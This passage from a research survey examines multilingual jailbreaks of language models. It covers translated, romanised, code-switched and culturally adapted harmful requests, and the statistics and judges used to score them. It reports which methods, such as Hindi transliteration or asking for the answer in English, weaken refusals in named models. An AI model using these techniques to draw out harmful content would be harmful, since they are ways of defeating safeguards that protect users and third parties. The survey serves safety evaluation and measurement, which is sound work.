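Anyanwu and colleagues measured understanding separately in their experiment. They wrote 400 harmful prompts in English, adapting 172 from existing test sets and composing 228 about Nigerian situations. They translated all of them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. The Nigerian setting was the same in all three versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of language reasonably well.

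Each prompt went to six models as a single message. Two native speakers per language then judged whether an answer was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt. The final figures come from a sample of 2,160 answers, or 120 for each model in each language.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Pidgin | Harmful, Yoruba | Refused, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
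| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 1% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 55% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

In Yoruba, refusals almost disappeared in every model except Gemini, but harmful answers became more common in only two of the six models, because most of the others understood little Yoruba. Qwen3 refused 1% of the Yoruba prompts and gave harmful answers to 1%, so almost all its answers were useless and harmless. In Pidgin, which most of the models understood better, harmful answers became more common in four of the six.

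GPT-4o mini is the clearest case of a model answering translated requests that it refused in English. Its refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 18% to 41%. This outcome is avoidable, since Gemini understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts and gave harmful answers to only 6%. Anyanwu and colleagues could not determine which part of Gemini's training explained the difference. Aya 101's developer trained it on 101 languages, including Yoruba, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts, so including a language in training does not guarantee understanding or safety.

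Some of the scores for understanding are odd. GPT-4o mini was scored as understanding only half of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. The annotators may have marked many of its refusals as failures to understand, but they cannot have done so for Gemini, which refused 69% of the English prompts and was scored as understanding 98%. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B gave more harmful answers than answers that showed understanding, possibly because it sometimes repeated a prompt word for word, and an annotator could reasonably mark a repeated insult as harmful.

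*The Language Barrier* (2024) had already reported the same two effects in GPT-4, which gave harmful answers more often in lower-resource languages but also gave answers that were less relevant to the request. This is the trade-off between weaker safeguards and weaker comprehension described earlier. In the Yoruba test, weaker safeguards had the larger effect on some of the six models, and weaker comprehension had the larger effect on the others.

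### How the choice of requests changes the result

A change of test set can evidently affect results more than a change of language. In English, Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to the 75 HarmBench requests, but it gave harmful answers to 34% of the Nigerian prompts, and its rate was about 27% in the multi-turn tests by Singhania and colleagues. Since all three results are for English, the differences must come from the requests, the length of the conversation and the scoring.

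Translation affects requests that already contain a jailbreak differently from direct requests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) translated WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, often set inside long role-play scenarios. Refusal rates rose in several languages, including Bengali, where they rose by 27.8 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 41.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. A judge model rated 99.7% of the translated prompts as faithful to the original intent, so poor translation is an unlikely cause.

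Even when the models did answer, their answers were less harmful than in English, with average scores of 51 and 55 out of 100 compared with 73. The paper suggests that the models are worse at following long role-play instructions outside English. That fits the weaker answers, but it explains the extra refusals less directly. Perhaps when a model follows the role-play poorly, the disguise also hides the harmful request less well, so the model refuses more often. A token limit on answers may also have lowered the scores by cutting off more of the answers outside English. For direct requests to the same models, harmfulness scores mostly rose after translation, so the paper recommends reporting direct and disguised requests separately.

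This may also explain why some models look safest outside English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that a Llama model failed most often in English on both HarmBench and a second test set. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, argue more generally that a single jailbreak success rate combines several causes, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed.

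### Which claims hold for which models

The claim that translation into a low-resource language usually gets past a model's refusals is based on tests of GPT-4 in 2023 with one set of requests. None of the newer experiments found a rate near 79% for single translated requests. A writer who quotes the claim should name the model and the year.

Translation alone can still get a refused request answered. It largely failed against the seven commercial models that Marx and Dunaiski tested, on 47 requests in four languages. But GPT-4o mini, one of those seven, gave harmful answers to 41% of the Yoruba prompts in the larger test by Anyanwu and colleagues. Migone's rates of 21.9% to 44.4% also suggest that widely used models remain substantially vulnerable, although these rates need independent confirmation and better control of translation quality.

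The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that translation often weakens refusals in models from 2024 and 2025 and makes harmful answers more common if the model still understands the request. The size of the increase varies between models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed none in either Yoruba or Pidgin. Multi-turn conversations succeed far more often than single requests, both in English and in the African languages tested, but the evidence doesn't settle whether using a language other than English adds to that success.

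None of the models named in these experiments is newer than 2025. The rates are therefore weak evidence about the flagship models of late 2026, which may have better safeguards in these languages but are probably also more proficient in them.

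## Measuring attack success across languages

A single attack success rate per language combines the effects of the model's safeguards, the choice of requests, and errors in translation and grading. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 harmful requests in English and to 30 of the same 100 in Bengali. Its safeguards may be weaker in Bengali, but translation and grading errors could also produce part of the gap. A bad translation may have turned a harmful request into a harmless one, so that answering it does no damage. The judge may have mistaken gibberish for help, or may read Bengali poorly and misgrade ordinary answers. Both numbers also depend on how safe the model is in general and how hard the chosen requests are to refuse.

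### Estimating each cause separately

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of right and wrong answers. In their study, the pupils are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe answer counts as right.

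The requests were the 315 in MultiJail, in English and nine other languages. The team sent them to 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four levels of randomness in the choice of words, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, for a total of 1.9 million answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded them from 1 (full help) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the team counted grades of 4 and 5 as safe. The chance of a safe answer is then:

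P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at zero and approaches 100% for large positive numbers and 0% for large negative ones.

| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | General safety of the model | Configuration |
| δ | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language | Configuration and language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Request |
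| γ | Extra difficulty that the language adds to every request | Language |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this request in this language | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

English is the reference, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. For a model with θ = 1 and a fairly easy request with β = −1 and α = 1, the sum in English is 1 − (−1) = 2, and the chance of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. In a second language with δ = 0, γ = 0.5 and τ = 1, the sum falls to 0.5 and the chance of a safe answer to 62%, so the attack succeeds 38% of the time instead of 12%.

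Most of that fall comes from τ. Removing the general difficulty of the language (γ) would raise the chance of a safe answer only to 73%. Removing τ would raise it to 82%, and a developer might be able to do that by correcting a single translation.

However, the data alone cannot separate γ from τ. If γ rises by 1 and every τ in that language falls by 1, the formula predicts the same answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" requests that seemed to behave alike in all languages and assumed that their τ was close to zero. They tested this procedure on simulated data with known values of γ and τ. In the simulations most like the real data, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable, which was always better than choosing at random. But when half of all requests were harder outside English and none were easier, 60% were unsuitable, which was worse than choosing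 at random. The estimates of γ and τ therefore depend on the assumption that many requests behave alike across languages.

Giving each model a single θ is also an assumption. It held up well on MultiJail, where a model that refused one kind of harm usually refused the others. It only narrowly held up on XSafety, a second multilingual test set.

The team also hid a random fifth of the results and tested how well the formula predicted them. It gave a randomly chosen safe result a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one about 94% of the time. Looking up the average for that request in that language did so 89% of the time. When the team hid a whole family of models, the lookup did slightly better than the formula (86% against 83%). The formula is therefore more useful for diagnosing failures than for predicting how safe a new developer's models will be.

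### Models that were least safe in English

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any other language. If language made no difference, English would be the least safe language in about six of the 61 by chance. The 22 are not independent, because they consist of all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude. In a smaller analysis that used each model only once, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models.

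Grok had by far the largest gap. It gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and the rates for its versions that do not reason before answering were 35.4% and 18.8%. OpenAI's models often showed the expected pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese. Open models also differ from one another. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that Llama failed most often in English, while translation raised the success rate against Olmo, another open model, from 0% to 13.7% on HarmBench.

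Grok might have looked safer in Javanese because it did not understand the requests. To check, Zhang and colleagues had a smaller OpenAI model look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers in English and three low-resource languages. It found them in about 4% of the Javanese answers and in under 2% of the Swahili and Bengali ones. Excluding these answers and those the provider had blocked raised the Javanese rate from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the English rate.

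This rules out incomprehension on the scale that Anyanwu and colleagues found in Yoruba, where some open models understood fewer than one request in ten. The check would miss subtler cases, because the auditing model had instructions to treat any refusal of a harmful request as genuine. A model that refused only because it recognised one alarming word would therefore pass.

Nobody has explained the reversal. MultiJail's requests were originally written in English, and their slang and phrasing may work best in that language. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, partly because they found the same pattern in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety. But XSafety's prompts were also translated from English, so that result doesn't rule out the explanation. Their better argument is that different model families reacted differently to identical prompts.

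The totals matched when the test was repeated on XSafety, but some of the configurations behind them changed. Eight of the Grok configurations no longer had their worst results in English, and eight OpenAI configurations now did. This makes a peculiarity of Grok a less likely cause, but it also means that a model's least safe language can change with the test set.

Almost all of the 16 models were closed, though DeepSeek publishes the weights of its chat models. Many were their developers' smaller, cheaper models. The findings may therefore not apply to other open models or to larger ones.

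### Translation errors

Average translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ in this experiment. Better translations had slightly lower values of τ, with a correlation of about −0.10. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translations, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ.

Single errors could still have large effects. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became a question about warming one, and translations of that request account for seven of the 15 highest values of τ. In another Bengali translation, a word for illegal drugs became one for medicine. The raters found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations, even though Deng and colleagues had used native speakers to produce them.

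The scale GPT-5.2 used for grading had no place for a harmless answer, such as an explanation of how to warm a car. It ran from a clear refusal to a full violation, with an extra grade for irrelevant or incoherent answers. The same problem affects some of the English originals. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless on their wording. One of these asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, and a model that refuses to help with that is scored as safe.

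The weak correlation is little reassurance for anyone who relies on machine translation, because the raters judged only 40 of the 945 translations to be poor or unintelligible, too few to affect the average much. The correlation may be different in a study like Migone's, where garbled translations were a known problem.

An easy safeguard is to translate each request with two different programs and discard requests whose translations differ too much. When *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* did this, no language's attack success rate changed by more than 2.4 percentage points. Both programs can make the same mistake, however, so a native speaker should still read the requests that produce the most surprising results.

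Good translations do not remove every difference either. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers review 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme values of τ, and they found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One request mentioned the American Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

### Counting only requests that were safe in English

Migone's measure, the bypass rate, covers only the requests that a model handled safely in English. Suppose that a model responds unsafely to 10 of 100 requests in English and to 30 in translation, with 8 requests in both groups. Of the 90 requests it handled safely in English, 22 get an unsafe response in translation, so the bypass rate is 22/90, or 24%. The plain attack success rate in translation is 30%, but it includes the 8 requests that also succeeded in English.

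The bypass rate only counts changes for the worse, so it excludes the two requests in the example that failed in English but became safe in translation. If a model failed on 22 of 100 requests in English and 12 in translation, with 8 in common, its bypass rate would be 4/78, or about 5%, even though translation had made it safer overall. For a model like Grok, the bypass rate needs to appear beside the ordinary rates.

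Random variation can also look like an effect of translation. If a model answers any harmful request unsafely one time in ten, whatever the language, then about 10% of the requests it refused in English would get unsafe answers when translated. A researcher can estimate this background rate by sending the refused requests in English a second time.

Conditioning makes comparisons between models harder as well, because each model is left with a different set of requests. An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking:

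| Requests counted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Those the model itself handled safely in English | 22 of 90 fail (24%) | 12 of 60 fail (20%) |
| Those both models handled safely in English | 8 of 55 fail (15%) | 11 of 55 fail (20%) |

Model A looks worse in the first row because it handled many difficult requests safely in English, and these could still fail in translation. Model B had already failed on most of them in English, so they dropped out of its total. Both rows are correct, but they measure different things. In Migone's study, three ways of conditioning likewise produced different rankings from the same answers. A ranking of models by bypass rate is therefore of little use unless it stays the same when the method changes.

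### The worst language and the margin of error

An average across languages can hide a high failure rate in one of them. If an application fails on 2 of 100 requests in each of nine languages and on 22 of 100 in a tenth, the average is 4%. An operator who sees only the average would not know that users of the tenth language face a failure rate 11 times as high as everyone else's, or that an attacker who can choose the language would pick that one. Reports should therefore give the rate for the worst language next to the average.

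A failure rate also needs a margin of error. For 22 failures in 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval (calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 15% to 31%. For 2 in 100, it runs from about 0.6% to 7%. The intervals do not overlap, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Smaller gaps between languages call for more caution, because the worst of ten results is partly due to chance. If the true failure rate were 4% in all ten languages and each were tested with 100 requests, there would still be about a two-in-three chance that at least one language showed seven or more failures. A researcher who picks out the worst language should test it again with new requests before drawing conclusions from its exact rate.

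A test that finds no unsafe answers does not rule out risk. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers in English, but the 95% confidence interval for its rate of unsafe answers extends to 7.1% for the 50 standard requests and 13.3% for the 25 requests in a second group. Unsafe answers were fairly clearly more common in the five other languages combined (35 of 375) than in English (0 of 75), but the interval for Tagalog alone (5 of 75) overlaps with the one for English.

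Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many requests. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) used 190 harmful requests for each of 36 combinations of languages, and its widest interval was still plus or minus 6.2 percentage points. These intervals account only for random sampling error. A biased judge or a mistranslated test set can put the true rate outside them, however many requests are used.

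### Repeated attempts

Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once may succeed the next time. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, then:

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. They also tested Llama 2, an open Meta model from 2023, with 50 harmful requests in plain English. When they sent each request once, the model gave no successful answers. When they sent each one 100 times, an LLM judge found at least one successful answer to half of the requests.

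Repeated attempts can raise an attack's success rate more in one language than in another, even if the rates for a single attempt are equal. Suppose that in one language a model always answers the same 10 of 100 requests and always refuses the rest. An attacker who tries each request ten times still succeeds with 10% of them. In another language, the model has a 10% chance of answering any given request on each attempt. After ten attempts at each request, the attacker can expect to have succeeded with about 65%.

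Zhang and colleagues found that models answered less consistently in low-resource languages, where they more often refused a request on some attempts and answered it on others. A test with one run per language therefore tends to underestimate what a persistent attacker could achieve in those languages. Their simulations also suggest that single runs are too noisy to show much about how models differ. The main pattern accounted for only 24% of the variation in the simulated results with one run and 73% with ten.

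### Errors by the judge

The choice of judge can matter more than anything else in the experiment. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, sent them to three small open models and translated the answers back into English. They scored the attack in three ways, counting the best result among the four languages for each request.

| Judge | Successful attacks |
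|---|---|
| Search for standard refusal phrases | 96.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 62.7% |
| LLM judge that scored how specific and convincing the answer was | 2.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks the team tested according to the first two judges, and the least successful according to the third. The final answers from one model help explain the disagreement. In 31 of 50 cases, the model translated the request into English instead of answering it. Such an answer gives no help, but a search for refusal phrases counts it as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. The team did not check the LLM judge against human labels, so its figure of 2.7% may also be wrong, but 96% is clearly far too high.

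A judge that works well in English can also make attack success rates appear to differ between languages when they are the same. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Yoruba, and that the judge catches 90% of them in both. If it wrongly flags 3% of safe answers in English and 10% in Yoruba, the measured success rates will be about 5% and 12%.

Translating answers into English before judging them introduces errors of its own. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026) scored the same answers directly and again after Google Translate had translated them into English. For a Claude Sonnet model in Yoruba, the attack success rate fell from 41.9% to 14.3%, a difference of 29 answers out of 105. The share of answers in which the model seemed to recognise the intent behind the request rose from 51.4% to 96.2% for GPT-4o in Zulu, but fell from 88.6% to 78.1% for the Claude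 model. The comparison changed both the language and the judge's instructions, so it cannot establish which set of scores is more accurate. To settle the difference in the Yoruba success rate, a native speaker would have to read the 29 or so disputed answers.

A second LLM judge is a useful check, but two judges can agree and both be wrong. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared an instruction to reply in English with an instruction to reply in the language of a web page. The second instruction raised the share of harmful answers by 7.1 percentage points according to GPT-4o's ratings and by 5.4 points according to GPT-5.5's. Under both sets of ratings, the share rose in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo and fell in Swahili, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. However, both judges are OpenAI models and could make the same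 mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues compared judges from three developers on 9,450 answers and found the lowest agreement in Javanese. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge raised the attack success rate for GPT-4o mini from 6.6% to 9.7%, an increase of only 3.1 points but nearly half the original rate. Claude also judged Grok more severely than GPT-5.2 did, by a similar number of points, so the difference may not reflect leniency by GPT-5.2 towards a model from the same developer.

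Their human check is weaker than its agreement rates suggest. Two of the paper's authors graded 300 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether an answer was safe 93% and 97% of the time. But the check covered only 30 answers per language, and the team had native speakers only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They used Google Translate for the other non-English languages. Agreement was perfect in Swahili and noticeably lower in Bengali, but this difference may reflect the small samples and the translation more than GPT-5.2's judging.

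Native speakers are still the best available check, although they disagree with one another. In the joint test by government institutes, annotators also sometimes changed their own verdict when they saw the same prompt again. Answers that combine a warning with part of the harmful instructions are hard to grade in any language. Vij and colleagues recommend clearer rules for ambiguous cases and more than one label per answer, so that an annotator can record separately whether an answer was harmful, off topic or incoherent. They also suggest varying the judge's model and the wording and language of its instructions, and automatically flagging borderline answers for review.

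## Mixed languages, transliteration and the language of the answer

Most of the experiments so far translate the whole request into one other language, written in its usual script. But people often mix languages within a sentence or type Hindi in Latin letters, and an attacker can do the same. An attacker can also ask for the answer in a different language from the question.

### Ordinary writing and disguised writing

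Code-switching is the mixing of two or more languages in one text, such as an English sentence with a few Hindi words in it. Transliteration keeps the language but changes the script. Romanisation is transliteration into Latin letters, as when a Hindi speaker types "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?"). Translationese is text with traces of translation, such as stiff phrasing or odd word choices.

Hardly anyone writes to a shop or a clinic in cipher, replacing letters or words according to a rule, so a coded message gives an operator some reason for suspicion. Mixed or romanised text doesn't, because many people normally write that way. In a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages cited in *The Invisible Gap* (2026), 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a study of Indian Twitter users in which the share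 who preferred a mix of Hindi and English rose from 44.9% in 2014 to 56.3% after 2020. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that this mix is also common among software developers.

*Script Gap* (2025) tested models on messages to a maternal-health service with 41 million patients, where 56% of messages are romanised. The models were worse at sorting romanised messages by urgency, with an average performance penalty of 8.6%. Their written reasoning still captured the patients' symptoms, so they seem to have interpreted the messages correctly but failed to sort them reliably. People who write in romanised text may therefore already get worse service, and an operator who blocked such text as a precaution would reject more than half of the messages sent to this service.

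### The Minionese experiment

In *Minionese*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) compared these changes on the same requests. They paired each of 385 harmful requests from AdvBench with a harmless one of similar structure and length. They used Google Translate to cover 18 languages in four tiers, from well-resourced ones such as English and German to low-resource ones such as Yoruba and Guaraní.

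Each pair came in four versions, with plain translation as the baseline. For code-switching, the team translated only the words that distinguished the harmful request from its harmless twin and left the rest in English. For transliteration, they wrote the translated text in another script, using Cyrillic for Romance languages such as French, and the Latin alphabet for the others. They produced translationese by translating a request out of English, back into English and out again. They sent the resulting 55,440 prompts to three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They counted an attack as successful if WildGuard, a safety classifier, did not label the answer a refusal.

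Under plain translation, the average success rate against Llama rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% in the two lowest. In the lowest tier, it was nearly 80% for Llama, 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya. The other changes raised the rate in some languages and lowered it in others, as these examples show:

| Change | Language and model | Plain translation | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
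| Transliteration | Hindi, Llama | 15% | 99% |
| Transliteration | Korean, Aya | 14% | 98% |
| Transliteration | Yoruba, Qwen | 75% | 0% |
| Translationese | Hindi, Llama | 15% | 48% |
| Translationese | Korean, Aya | 14% | 51% |
| Code-switching | Yoruba, Llama | 100% | 82% |
| Code-switching | Zulu, Llama | 97% | 85% |

Ifebi and colleagues conclude that each change succeeds for a different reason. They argue that transliteration depends on script. It works on languages that normally use a non-Latin script because the model's internal signal of harm collapses when that script disappears. Code-switching supposedly makes it harder for the model to identify the language, which would explain why it works in every tier. With plain translation into languages such as Turkish or Hindi, the model detects the harm, but the signal is too weak along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

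The evidence for these explanations is uneven. The main internal measurements come from plainly translated prompts, so the accounts of transliteration and code-switching rest mostly on the pattern of success rates. Ifebi and colleagues leave a direct test of the code-switching explanation to future work. For translationese, they suggest that repeated translation makes the phrasing more natural, but they also say the result has the statistical marks of machine translation. Another possible explanation is that the requests lost some of their harmful meaning during repeated translation.

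Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so romanising it should change little, yet the success rate against Qwen fell from 75% to 0%. The paper reports that romanised Yoruba scored 38 points below the English baseline and romanised Russian 48 points below it. If Yoruba scored 0%, the baseline would be 38% and Russian would have scored −10%, which is impossible. The claim about script needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

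Ifebi and colleagues also describe a sharp drop between the second and third tiers, from 75% to 31%, in the share of cases where Llama mostly refuses. These percentages match 12 and 5 of the 16 combinations of four languages and four changes in each tier, so they seem to describe combinations, not individual requests. One unusual language can account for up to four of the 16, and the third tier includes Swahili, where translated requests succeeded about 95% of the time against Qwen and Aya.

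### Answers that are neither refusals nor help

The bigger problem is that the definition of success, like Ivanova's measure of compliance, includes confused and irrelevant answers. Ifebi and colleagues excluded answers that were very short, contained garbled characters or were in an unexpected language. Nearly all answers passed this check, but it did not test whether they were relevant to the request.

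In the Yoruba test by Anyanwu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused no prompts but gave harmful answers to only 11% of them. Under the Minionese definition, the attack success rate would have been about 100%, which is what Ifebi and colleagues report for the same model in Yoruba. The two teams used different requests, but a model that rarely gives harmful answers could still produce the Minionese figure.

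Code-switching may also inflate the success rates. If a model does not know the few Yoruba words in an otherwise English request, the rest is a harmless sentence with a gap in it, and a harmless answer is then counted as a successful attack. This could be why code-switching appears to keep working in the lowest tier.

The rates are more informative when the model understands the text well. The jump from 15% to 99% for romanised Hindi suggests that Llama's refusals nearly vanished, although it is unknown how many of the answers were useful. The result for romanised Chinese is harder to interpret, because without tone marks the text is ambiguous even to fluent readers. WildGuard can also judge whether a response is harmful, so scoring the same answers for harm would resolve much of this uncertainty.

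### One request in three written forms

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026), a study of Bangla, separates refusal from help more clearly. It used 2,049 test prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a mix of Bangla with English, Hindi or Urdu. The study tested six models on the unsafe prompts. Two LLM judges scored the responses, and a third resolved disagreements. The table shows how often each model complied with the more serious requests.

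| Model | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 47.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 37.2% | 41.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 41.1% | 40.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 23.3% | 29.6% |
| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 35.4% | 21.9% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 34.9% | 17.8% |
| Average | 35.8% | 36.6% | 34.0% |

Romanisation raised compliance in four models by 3 to 9 points but lowered it sharply in TigerLLM and Command A+. These two also did badly on romanised prompts that were merely offensive and deserved a useful reply, and Kabir and colleagues infer that they did not understand the text. On average, romanisation slightly reduced compliance, but the share of suitable responses to the same serious requests also fell, by roughly 8 to 10 points. Counting only refusals would have made the attack look more successful. "Compliance" here also includes fairly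 slight help, and only 5% to 22% of answers gave material or direct assistance.

The effect on filters was larger. PolyGuard missed 32.7% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 60.4% in Latin letters, and IndicGuard's rate rose from 30.3% to 62.9%. Mixing languages added only two or three percentage points to either rate. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer prompts in Latin letters than in Bangla script, though still more than half. Unicode normalisation, which gives equivalent characters a single encoding, would not help because it leaves Latin letters unchanged.

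Software generated the romanised and mixed prompts, and nobody checked them by hand. To mix languages, the team replaced about 40% of the words without following the grammar that bilingual speakers use, so natural mixing could have a different effect. *IndicJR* (2026), a set of 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, gave a conflicting result. According to Kabir and colleagues, romanised and mixed input made jailbreaks less successful when the models had to answer in a fixed data format.

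The size of the effect also varies across other tests of mixed languages. In *SpeechJBB* (2026), which used spoken requests, mixing English with another language lowered the average refusal rate only from 81.54% to 79.32%. Deflections rose from 2.00% to 3.67%, which accounts for most of that drop. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* cites an experiment in which mixed-language prompts produced 46.7% more successful attacks than English ones.

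The same paper compared translating the instruction to the assistant with translating the harmful content. Refusal rates for the two approaches differed by 13.7 points for Mistral Small 4 in Spanish, but by less than 2 points for GPT-5.4-mini in both Spanish and Chinese. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* reports that, in tests of commercial image generators, deliberately chosen language mixtures got past safeguards far more often than random ones.

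### Asking for the answer in another language

In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 harmful questions in six persuasive styles, such as an appeal to authority, and translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. An LLM judge graded the answers of five open models from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full help), and grades of 4 and 5 counted as successful attacks. The average success rate was 72.3% in Hindi, 66.2% in English and 58.6% in Punjabi. The team suspects that the low rate in Punjabi is partly due to poor Punjabi rather than better safeguards.

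Mondal and colleagues also tested Punjabi prompts about illegal activity with an added instruction to answer in English. The success rate rose from 68.9% to 82.2%, with an increase for every persuasive style. The published percentages imply 30 questions in six versions, or 180 prompts, and a rise from 124 successes to 148. They do not name the model, but the 68.9% rate matches their result for Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. The experiment covers one kind of harm in one language, and because each question appears six times, it provides weaker evidence than 180 separate questions would.

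The increase may reflect more complete answers rather than fewer refusals. Across all kinds of harm, Gemma3-4B refused about 20% of the Punjabi prompts and gave hints or incomplete help for another 16%. If it could express itself better in English, some of those partial answers would become complete, which could add 13 points to the success rate without any drop in refusals. The model may also have refused less often, but the comparison includes only success rates, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

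Poor language skills do not explain every low attack success rate in the study. According to the LLM judge, Llama-3-Nanda-10B, trained mainly on Hindi and English, refused 15% of the Hindi prompts but 59.5% of the Bengali and 55.0% of the Punjabi ones. The lower success rates in Bengali and Punjabi therefore came with more refusals.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* found an effect in the opposite direction in its experiment on reply languages. When four closed models had to answer English requests in the web page's language, harmful answers became 12.3 points more common in Chinese and Hindi, but the change in Igbo and Swahili was only 1.4 points, within the margin of error. Across the four languages, 52% of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English.

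Requiring the small open models to answer in Igbo or Swahili reduced harmful answers by 13.3 points. An automated audit classed only 17.9% of their harmless answers in these languages as refusals, and 79.2% as either unusable text or cases where the model declined because of the language. No human checked these labels, but they are consistent with the small models becoming less capable rather than more careful.

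The two experiments are therefore compatible. A model with poor Punjabi may give more complete harmful answers when it can use English, while a model fluent in Hindi may refuse less often when it has to answer in Hindi. An experiment could test this by using the same prompts with both reply languages and recording refusals separately from incomplete answers.

The language a model reasons in before it answers may also matter, and moving away from English can make a model more cautious. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to attack a defenceless opponent. When an English prompt told the model to reason in Japanese, its rate of recommending a strike fell from 93% to 37%. Five models showed no such effect because they recommended a strike in nearly every condition.

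## Cultural adaptation

Cultural adaptation rewrites the content of a request for a local setting, rather than only changing its language or script. Several experiments found that models answer harmful requests more often after such a rewrite, but a large Korean experiment found the opposite. The results conflict partly because "cultural" can mean several things, and partly because rewriting a request can also make it more detailed.

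### Three meanings of "cultural"

The simplest kind of adaptation moves a familiar harm to a local setting. For example, a request for help forging a school certificate might name a West African exam board instead of an American one. Forgery is wrong in both places, so a translated English test can show whether a model will help with it, but not whether local names make the model more likely to help.

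Other harms exist only because of local law, history or custom. In Thailand, for example, insulting the king is a serious crime. American test writers, who are used to satire of their own president, would have no reason to include a request for a poem mocking the king, and might count a refusal as overcautious if they did. People disagree about whether a model should refuse such a request, since some regard the law itself as the harm, but an operator in Thailand still needs to know what the model would do.

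Sometimes only the wording is local. For example, a social media post might refer to the people of one region by the name of a dish. Readers in that country would recognise the slur, but outsiders would think the post was about food. A test translated from English will miss this slur because it starts from English insults, and a judge who reads the post in English translation will probably miss it too.

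Most of the evidence concerns familiar harms in local settings.

### Culture or detail?

The argument for adapted tests is that translated prompts keep the institutions, threats and social norms of an English-speaking country, so they do not resemble what local people write. A model that learned to refuse mainly from English examples may refuse a translated version of a familiar scenario but not the local equivalent. In that case, a translated test will understate the risk.

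Adapting a prompt to another culture often changes more than its cultural references. *TukaBench* adapted 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public English test set, to African settings. One original asks for a guide to cheating in online exams, while the African version asks what tactics schools in Uganda use to cheat in two national exams. The adapted prompt has local names and more detail, and it asks what other people do instead of asking for a guide. Any of these changes might make a model more likely to answer. The researchers acknowledge that the adapted prompts are typically richer than the originals and not directly equivalent.

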